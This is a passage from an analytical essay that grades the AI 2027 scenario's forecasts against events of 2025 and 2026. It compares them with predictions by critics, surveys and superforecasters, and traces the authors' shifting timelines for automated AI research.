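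That is roughly what happened before the midterm elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in late October. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, acknowledges that AI is not on Gallup's list of the most important issues, but predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. AI was gaining attention in 2026 but was still far from a national priority, so a better measure would have reduced the AI Futures Project's error without eliminating it.

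### Why governments and the public were harder to predict

Most of AI 2027's technology forecasts extend trends that many companies contribute to, so if one company's data center is late or its new model disappoints, another usually keeps the trend going. Nationalizing Chinese AI research, by contrast, depends on one leader's decision, and no trend shows when he will make it. The China chapter's claims about computing power and the gap between models, which extended trends, were much more accurate than its claims about policy.

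The policy claims also depend on each other. China's leader must decide to act, the companies must cooperate, their researchers must join one organization, and most new chips must go to one place. If each step had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only 13%. The sequence's failure is therefore weaker evidence against AI 2027's view of AI than a missed trend would be.

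The authors may also have expected leaders to see AI as they did. In the scenario, Chinese officials fear that they are losing a race that will decide the future. In reality, Chinese companies were only months behind in mid-2026 and their cheap models had customers around the world, so the government had less obvious reason to take over a successful industry. Public attention to AI also depends on what else is in the news. A footnote in AI 2027 mentions "a new war in the Middle East" as the kind of crisis that would rank above AI among the White House's priorities.

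Officials responded to AI through export rules, defense contracts and talks with China, but without the single national projects that would have made their response easy to foresee. The lack of numbers does not explain why these claims were difficult, since the AI Futures Project judged in February 2026 that most of the scenario's claims without numbers for 2025 were on pace. Those claims, however, were mainly about AI products and the companies that make them. AI 2027 also did not always expect governments to act too soon. It described a major government intervention as unlikely before someone had built an automated research engineer, but the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

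## How skeptics' and other forecasters' predictions fared

Most people who gave numbers for AI progress in 2025 and 2026 underestimated it, while AI 2027 usually overestimated it somewhat. For 2025, AI 2027 did at least as well as a large survey of forecasters on the main questions that both covered. Skeptics correctly predicted that general-purpose agents would be unreliable in 2025, as did AI 2027. Many of its critics dispute only its predictions for 2027 and later, or criticize its reasoning without giving dates of their own, so nobody can score their claims yet.

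### Gary Marcus's predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, listed 25 predictions for 2025 in *Review of past predictions*, around New Year. He reviewed the scenario a few months later in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, and at the end of the year he published a new list in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*.

| Made | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Agents will be "far from reliable" in 2025 | Right |
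| Start of 2025 | AI companies' profits will be modest or nonexistent | Right |
| Start of 2025 | Valuations of major AI companies may start to fall in 2025 | Wrong: OpenAI's reached $500 billion in October |
| Spring 2025 | Reliable agents that truly advance AI research are unlikely by the end of 2025 | Right |
| Spring 2025 | Systems like Agent-1 will probably stay in a demo phase "for years" | Wrong by February 2026 |
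| End of 2025 | 2025 will be known as the year of the peak bubble | Wrong so far |
| End of 2025 | AI will be an issue in the 2026 midterm elections | Right, mainly because of data centers |

Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Many were safe predictions, for example that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace few radiologists. His tally also leaves out the riskier predictions he made with medium or low confidence, including the one about valuations.

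Marcus's prediction about agents was more useful, and others reached the same conclusion. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport describes ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. He notes that no kind of work besides coding got an equivalent of Claude Code that year. Marcus had allowed for exceptions in "very narrow use cases", but coding turned out to be a large exception.

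In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus argued that a task with many steps gives an unreliable system many chances to fail. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, for example, finishes a 50-step task without error only 36% of the time. The same arithmetic shows why agents could improve so quickly afterward. Raising the success rate per step to 99.8% raises the rate for the whole task to 90%.

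Marcus was right about Agent-1 as of the end of 2025 but wrong about what came next. The AI Futures Project accepts that at the end of 2025 AIs were helping a lot with coding but less with the rest of AI research. Claude Opus 4.6, the closest match for Agent-1, was on sale less than a year after his review. Marcus and AI 2027 also disagreed less than it appeared, because AI 2027 never said that Agent-1 would be reliable.

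### Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as AI 2027. They think AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses adopt new technology slowly and AI needs real-world feedback to improve. People often treat the two works as opposites, so their near-term predictions should differ.

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* hardly disagree about the near future. In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong near-term disagreements and found none. That November, the two teams wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk, listing what they agreed on. Both thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if an AI still could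 not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

Some of the expectations both teams shared already look too cautious. The list of benchmarks included ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99% in September 2026. The essay also says that in early 2029 AIs "will not be able to independently discover new science", but ten months after it appeared, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This doesn't fully refute the claim, because mathematics needs no laboratory.

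Narayanan and Kapoor, writing as AI Snake Oil, made one bold prediction with a date. According to Khoja in *AI and Its Consequences*, they said that AI would not outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events for at least a decade. Khoja and a coauthor gave a 60% chance that AI would outperform them by the end of November 2026.

The evidence favors Khoja. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, replied in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that superforecasters still led the overall ranking and were almost 50% more accurate than the best AI on questions taken from prediction markets. It added that the questions with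 known answers were mostly short-term ones with plenty of data, which suit AI. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equaled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

This dispute is about the best human forecasters, but the original claim was about trained people in general. Systems nearly as good as superforecasters very probably beat most trained people already, so the predicted wait of at least a decade was far too long.

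### Bets and predictions about 2027 and later

Kokotajlo and colleagues offered $100 to anyone who found an error in AI 2027, at least $250 to anyone who changed their minds on an important forecast, and bets to anyone who disagreed. They complained that most proposed bets came down to the main point of disagreement, whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, and that they could bet on that only so many times.

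They accepted one such bet, for $100 at even odds, on whether AI would become a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Another critic, Jan Kulveit, bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right. Those odds make sense for him only if he thinks AI 2027 has less than a one in nine chance of being as accurate. The judges will decide in April 2028, so the bet covers the year in which the scenario is most likely to go wrong.

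Several other critics expect AI 2027 to look right for a while. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Matthew Barnett, who expected it to "look ~correct based on vibes until around 2029" but didn't expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year before 2030. Ege Erdil gave only a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress toward AI that can do everything people can. Erdil could therefore accept nearly every benchmark score AI 2027 predicts and still reject its conclusion.

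The most detailed counter-forecast is *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by a programmer (Lunt, 2025). It predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most coders or AI researchers, AI will not substantially speed up software projects, and people will broadly accept that language models are reaching a plateau. None of these predictions is due yet. The weak growth in software releases supports the one about projects, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled makes a recognized plateau by next year look unlikely.

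Lunt's reasoning is easier to test. It divides human thought into "shallow" thinking, which covers recall and step-by-step logic, and "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious makes useful new connections. Lunt's theory is that language models do only shallow thinking well, because information passes through a fixed number of layers and they can't explore many paths at once. Lunt argued that a model that has seen millions of similar problems can solve even olympiad problems without deep thinking. That explanation doesn't work for problems nobody had solved before, so the mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the theory. These results are much less relevant to Lunt's doubts about jokes, prose and business ideas.

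### FutureSearch's dissent

FutureSearch, one of the project's own forecasters, adapted the timelines model and got a median arrival date of 2032 for the superhuman coder, the latest among the forecasters. It cited research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention as reasons.

Events in 2025 seemed to support this view. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032, the same as FutureSearch's. Then coding agents improved faster than expected, and in April both men moved their medians earlier by about a year and a half. FutureSearch moved its median from 2032 to 2031. It still considered the scenario's date of March 2027 unlikely, but found the rest of the story less farfetched than it had a year earlier.

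One of its three reasons had come true by then, though with little visible effect on the pace of research. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the defense secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for firms connected to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and a judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch compared this with a passage in AI 2027, set in May 2027, in which OpenBrain sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers". But in autumn 2026, METR found that Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

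FutureSearch's original date may still prove more accurate than the scenario's. So far, though, its reasons for expecting delay have come to look weaker, and FutureSearch has itself revised its forecast toward less delay.

### Attacks on the reasoning

In his review, Marcus also tries to show how improbable the whole scenario is. He assumes that it depends on eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, a figure he calls generous. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

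The weak point of Marcus's calculation is its assumption that the events are independent. An AI that can automate research is much more likely to solve the next technical problem too. If the first event had a 5% chance and each later one had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1%. That is still low, but it is more than 200 million times higher than Marcus's figure. A detailed story is always improbable as a whole, as AI 2027 acknowledged, so this kind of calculation can't show whether the story's general direction is right.

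Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives a more useful critique by listing what must be true for superintelligence to arrive so soon:

- AI has to speed up its own development enormously.
- Its abilities have to become much more even than they are now.
- Nearly all the progress has to happen inside the laboratory, without years of feedback from real use.
- People have to build the first AI that speeds up research this much largely without such help.

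The blog illustrates the first condition with the 2,500-fold speed-up that AI 2027 reaches at the end. AIs might choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each with 1/25 of the computing power. Together, these gains give 10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500. Each would be remarkable, and the scenario needs all of them or something equivalent.

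The evidence on these conditions is mixed. AI is already helping with its own development, which makes the fourth condition easier to meet. But AI's abilities were still very uneven in 2026, when models that could solve famous mathematical problems judged research ideas poorly.

Others object that AI 2027's numbers are guesses. titotal showed this for the timelines model, and Lunt for the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027's supplement gives a 15% chance that this step takes no time. Otherwise, it estimates that the step would take people about four years, a figure it gets by averaging guesses of two and five years. According to a Forecasting newsletter (2025), AI 2027 underrated unknown unknowns. These criticisms are fair, but they apply equally to anyone who confidently names a later date. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's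 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, puts the start of AI's self-improvement loop anywhere from two to ten years away.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey provides the best comparison for 2025 because it asked about many of the same things as AI 2027. It began before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Most of the 421 participants read AI Digest's newsletter or followed it on X, and they were unusually confident about AI progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something like human extinction.

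| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
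| Americans who name technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while people were still submitting forecasts. Those who answered before o3's announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterward were about 10% too high. The combined median was almost exactly right.

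Many forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks to "High", which it did. In both cases they underestimated either what the models could do or how openly companies would report it.

Forecasters made their largest error on revenue. The survey's starting value included a figure for OpenAI that was several months old, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even if forecasters had known that and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold. Some forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it, compared with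 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at predicting the next year's benchmark results than people who expected it later. Those with later timelines scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared several groups' predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

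Many of his examples come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that he joined in August 2025. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

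Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, some 28 years too late. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict this kind of progress, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

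Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also forgot that a low benchmark score tends to grow exponentially at first, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Jessicata reviewed predictions about 2025 and concluded the opposite, that they mostly overestimated AI. The two reviews covered different people. Todd mainly used panels that had to answer every question, whereas jessicata collected striking public statements, which people who expect nothing unusual seldom make. A typical example is Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which she judged mostly false.

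Some of the statements she marked wrong came true fairly soon afterwards. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Anthropic reported reaching that share in September 2026, 18 months after his prediction, and only for its own code. That fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Another forecaster had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and was about nine months too early.

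Most of Todd's groups were right, though, to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes an earlier tournament in which individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. *AI 2027* also largely extended current trends for 2025 and 2026, which may explain why it did well compared with people who used more judgment.

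### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, predicted on 14 January 2026 that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours. It at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks that take people more than eight hours. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

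Her correction may have been too large. METR's November update put the best models at about 40 hours, which is 1.7 times her first forecast. Her second forecast is 2.5 times METR's estimate. The year isn't over and METR has changed its tasks, but her original range may have barely included the right answer.

Cotra also made ten predictions about specific achievements, five with an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and five with a 20% chance. In August she reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence:

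- Models had beaten Pokémon and solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. All three were 80% predictions.
- They had in effect met a 20% prediction about publishable mathematics, although they might not have been able to write the paper.
- A coherent four-minute video seemed likely by the end of the year.
- Organizing a wedding was still far off.

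Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities still look reasonable. She gave five milestones an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, which implies five expected successes, and four successes by August plus a probable fifth by December would match that. She also points out that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

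### How AI 2027 compares

Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on the 70–90% estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which AI 2027's own team made. Comparing its errors with other forecasters' errors on the same questions is a better test. AI 2027 gave no end-of-2025 scores for OSWorld, Cybench and RE-Bench, so the next table takes its values from straight lines drawn to or between its targets.

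| End of 2025 | AI 2027 | AI Digest survey | Outcome | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 72.5% | 60% | 72.6% | AI 2027 |
| Cybench | 73% | 62% | 82% | AI 2027 |
| RE-Bench | 1.13 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About equal |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 85% | 88% | 80.9% | About equal |
| Revenue | $18 billion (leader) | $16 billion (three companies) | $20 billion and $30.4 billion | AI 2027 |

AI 2027 had a few more months of information than the survey. When it came out, the best OSWorld score had risen to 38%, from 24.5% when the survey began, and newer revenue figures were available. This could explain much of its lead on OSWorld but not its lead on revenue, because the survey's revenue forecast would have been far too low even with the right starting value.

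AI 2027 compares less well with other forecasts for 2026, though it still did well on revenue. It predicted that the leading company would earn about $45 billion that year. According to *AI Forecasting*, a panel that Understanding AI assembled around the start of 2026 included a forecast of $15 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic earned more than that in the third quarter alone.

However, AI 2027's model put the 80% time horizon at about 120 hours by the end of 2026. Todd predicted six hours and thinks he is on course. If the true figure is about seven, AI 2027's forecast is about 17 times too high, while the three hours that most of the LEAP panel expected is too low by a factor of less than 2.5. Only Naam's higher estimate would make AI 2027's forecast closer than the panel's.

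AI 2027 also did worse than skeptical outsiders on politics. In October 2025, traders on *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a play-money prediction market, gave a 13% chance that China would nationalize its AI research. They gave a 70% chance that the leading company would earn $45 billion in 2026, which it very probably will. They did less well on training runs, giving a 57% chance that a public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would appear by the end of 2025, which probably didn't happen. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same weakness on politics in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, whose technical forecasts mostly held up but whose political and cultural ones mostly did not.

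## Overall scores and what they say about a fast takeoff

The AI Futures Project put overall progress at about 65% of AI 2027's pace in February 2026 and at about 75% in August. The project's other ways of choosing and averaging the predictions all give figures between 58% and 90%. AI 2027 was therefore a good guide to its first two years, if somewhat too fast. That is only weak evidence for the takeoff it places in 2027, because many people who doubt the takeoff expected the same trends up to then. METR's November finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is stronger evidence, and it persuaded the project to expect AI that can replace human researchers in 2027 after all.

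### From fifteen predictions to one number

The February score combines 15 numerical predictions, judged on data up to the end of 2025. Seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to group the predictions by category and average the categories, so that the seven compute predictions count as one category. This gave 58–66%.

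The same results can produce both answers. Suppose, for example, that each of the seven compute predictions has a pace of 95%, and each of the other eight, spread over four categories, has a pace of 57.5%. The average over predictions is (7 × 95 + 8 × 57.5)/15, or 75%. The average over the five categories is (95 + 4 × 57.5)/5, or 65%.

The project gave compute less weight because most of its uncertainty is about how capable a model will be for a given amount of computing power. That uncertainty can be large. A comment on the AI Futures Project's grading quotes a review of older forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing power, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient and 200% makes them 243 times as efficient,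 so a forecast could be right about computing power and still be wrong about algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 65.

Averaging by category also has a weakness, since a category with one poor measurement counts as much as a category with seven good ones. The research speed-up scored only 17%. With five equally weighted categories, raising that one result to 65% would raise the total by almost ten percentage points.

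### Why the score rose in August

In August the project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and it used 75% in its own calculations. If that figure measures the same thing as the earlier score of 65%, progress must have sped up a lot in between. At 65%, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the scenario. At 75%, the sixteen and a half months to mid-August covered 12.4 months of it. The last 7.5 months therefore covered 6.5 months of the scenario, a pace of 87%.

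Some of the rise is probably real, since revenue and coding agents did better in 2026 than the forecasters expected. But the AI Futures Project also changed what it counted. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the big miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also began to grade the research speed-up from public models separately from the speed-up from internal models.

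Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how far along AI is now, because a model that has since passed 85% on a benchmark is no longer short of that level. It makes less sense for judging forecasting skill, because the forecast was still most of a year too early. The February score is a better measure of that skill, although it covers only nine months.

### Self-grading and outside checks

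People who grade their own forecasts choose which claims to include, which starting values to use and when a vague claim is close enough to count as correct. The AI Futures Project lowered its score by averaging over categories and by measuring the research speed-up from the scenario's original starting value, but raised it by removing early misses. It published its estimates in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

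The project's verdicts on claims without numbers deserve less weight. It judged most of these on pace in February, but acknowledged that some were already true when AI 2027 came out. For example, AI 2027 says the leading company has a document of goals and rules for its models, which OpenAI already had.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, the reader's check from October 2025, found that the scenario was only about a month ahead of events. Commenters disagreed about how large a slowdown this implied. One counted August as four months after publication and calculated that progress by late September was 20–25% slower than predicted. Because scores were still a few points short, this commenter guessed that the real slowdown would be 40–50%. Another thought it was at least 33%, enough to turn two years into three. These estimates were based on two benchmarks and a difference of a few weeks. A one-month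 delay is a fifth of a five-month forecast but less than a twentieth of a 21-month one, so a check this early can't establish the long-run pace.

The reader who tracks 53 of the scenario's claims covers far more ground. In spring 2026 the tally was as follows:

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

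The first three rows add up to 27 claims, or 51% of a total that includes nine claims nobody could test yet. The share rises to 61% without those nine, and to 87% without the "emerging" claims as well. Counting only confirmed claims gives 26% of the full total. None of these percentages measures the pace of progress, so the 51% neither supports nor contradicts the project's 65% pace figure.

The tracker isn't fully independent either, because it uses the AI Futures Project's gradings as one of its reference points. The 70% estimate that GPT-5.4 Pro produced for another reader in March 2026 has the same problem, since the model started from the published 65% and adjusted it. The tracker's most useful result is that several predictions about hacking and the military came true early, while most of those about general capabilities were running late, a pattern that can't be seen in an average.

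### What a slower pace does to the dates

The AI Futures Project converts a pace into new dates with a simple formula:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) / pace

AI 2027 has OpenBrain training Agent-2 in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the same events would happen in December 2027. The table applies the formula to the main estimates of the pace.

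| Pace | Events of January 2027 | Events of the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest by category) | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% (February estimate) | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% (August estimate) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% (median prediction) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% (top of August range) | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the start of the takeoff by about a year and its end by more than a year and a half. Even the slowest pace puts superintelligence before 2030. Without another reason to expect progress to slow down, the delays so far give little support to the view that AI 2027 is absurd.

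The starting date also matters. The project forecast the Automated Coder for mid-2027 by applying a 75% pace to a starting date at the beginning of 2027. In the scenario, the slightly stronger superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, which the same pace would delay until late October.

### Why the pace may change

The formula stretches the takeoff along with everything before it. At 65% of the predicted pace, the year from January 2027 to the end of the scenario takes 18 and a half months. But slow progress before a takeoff doesn't mean the takeoff itself will be slow. If AI 2027 predicts automated AI research too early but is right about what happens next, the takeoff will start in December 2027 and end a year later, about half a year sooner than the formula implies.

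In February the project also expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years. With that slower growth, the takeoff in its model ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, about two years, instead of from late 2027 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo's own median for the takeoff's length was about one year, so he evidently didn't trust the slower version of the later chapters.

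Help from AI could instead speed up progress. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, events had reached month 13 of the story by 1 December 2026, eight months short of its January 2027. Covering those eight months at the same pace would take another year, so the takeoff would begin in December 2027. If the pace rose by half, to 97.5%, the takeoff would begin in August 2027. But the scenario already assumes that AI speeds up research, so the real pace would rise relative to the story only if the speedup were larger than assumed.

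*Checking in on AI-2027* also raised the possibility that small delays could compound. If better research agents accelerate progress, getting them late postpones that acceleration. It argued that this probably wouldn't matter much for the delays of 2025, because the scenario has only a modest speed-up before 2027.

Assuming a constant pace is therefore a reasonable way to make a first guess about a trend, such as revenue over the next few months, but it is a poor way to forecast a period in which the speed of progress is in dispute.

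### The authors' forecasts moved later, then earlier

Kokotajlo and Lifland became less confident during 2025 that a takeoff would happen soon, then more confident during 2026. The table shows their median forecasts for successive milestones. The Automated Coder comes before the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. AGI, as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it, comes after both.

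| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
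| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

According to the AI Futures Project, in July 2025 Lifland moved his forecast to a later date because of corrections to the timelines model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. Early results from the project's new model then added two more years. Kokotajlo wrote in November that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

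The change in April 2026 came mainly from METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo and colleagues had assumed that the time horizon doubled every five and a half months. After METR revised its tasks and new models stayed on the faster trend, Kokotajlo changed this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. The group also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would soon be automated, though many other researchers disagreed.

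In August the authors added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that the part due to AI, which is uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the part due to AI doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part due to AI then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

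*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that this approach, revenue and time horizons all led to similar dates in the authors' full model. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same person guessed the inputs for each method, including how much revenue or uplift an Automated Coder would imply. The authors acknowledged that they might have favored numbers that confirmed their views.

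Their ranges were also wide. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range for the same milestone ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, their coauthor, had a median of January 2029 and a range that ended in 2050.

Three months later, all the authors expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. In August Kokotajlo, the most confident of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 now ranged from 35% to 65%. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending the new data:

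| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their model, using only simulations that match METR's November estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much AI's effect on research grows per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's work that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

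The five results in the table aren't independent, because the methods share much of their evidence. The earliest date is the least reliable. Fewer than 4% of the simulations based on Kokotajlo's assumptions had matched METR's estimate, and the authors could not determine why the model had been wrong. The few that did may have matched for reasons that don't apply in reality. When the authors also required the simulations to show a smaller speed-up in May 2026, which seems realistic, the predicted date moved later.

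Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that people were changing their minds too quickly. Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's conclusions, using a calculation in which AI made each researcher seven times as fast. But if that were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times. That figure leaves out what GPT-5.2 already contributed, and Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI, but 1.3 is still far below 7.

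Extra computing power for experiments could explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli estimates that doubling this computing power relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any more help from AI. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more computing power, so the two effects probably occurred together.

A reader of the February grading asked whether each new piece of data could cause big swings in the forecasts, and evidently it can. Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI later by more than two years in 2025, and one report then led the whole group to move its forecasts much earlier. Forecasters can reasonably change direction, since they should immediately make any revision they can predict. But medians that move this much are rough guesses, and the November medians could move again just as quickly.

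### Late or wrong in kind

A slower version of AI 2027 would have been right about the 85% score on SWE-bench Verified, which came later than predicted. But changing the pace can't correct a forecast that describes the wrong events, as the forecast that China would nationalize its AI research appears to do. There is no sign that the government has completed even the first steps, and it won't necessarily do so in a few more months.

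Partial progress is the best way to tell a late prediction from a wrong one before the outcome is clear, though a government can act suddenly after years of doing nothing. An average over all predictions hides this difference, which matters more for the takeoff than the average does. If AI takes twice as long as predicted to automate research, the scenario's warnings still apply, and there is more time to act on them. The warnings mostly don't apply if automated research runs into limits that more time doesn't remove.

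The way the team wrote the story also made some lateness likely. Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out that adding up the most likely duration of each step usually gives too short a total. For example, if a step has a 50% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking six, its most likely duration is one month, but its average is 2.3. Ten such steps in a row would take ten months if each took its most likely time, but 23 months on average.

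One of the scenario's authors replied that they had not simply chosen the most likely option at each step, because they also wanted the overall course of events to be plausible. The original argument still helps explain why events fell behind the scenario. It also suggests that events in the later chapters, which contain many new steps in quick succession, are more likely to be delayed than those in the earlier chapters, which mostly extended trends.

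### How much should two good years change anyone's mind?

To learn from a scenario, Kokotajlo writes the most plausible detailed course of events he can, waits, and checks whether the world is roughly following it. If it is, he makes the rest of the story faster or slower to match the actual pace.

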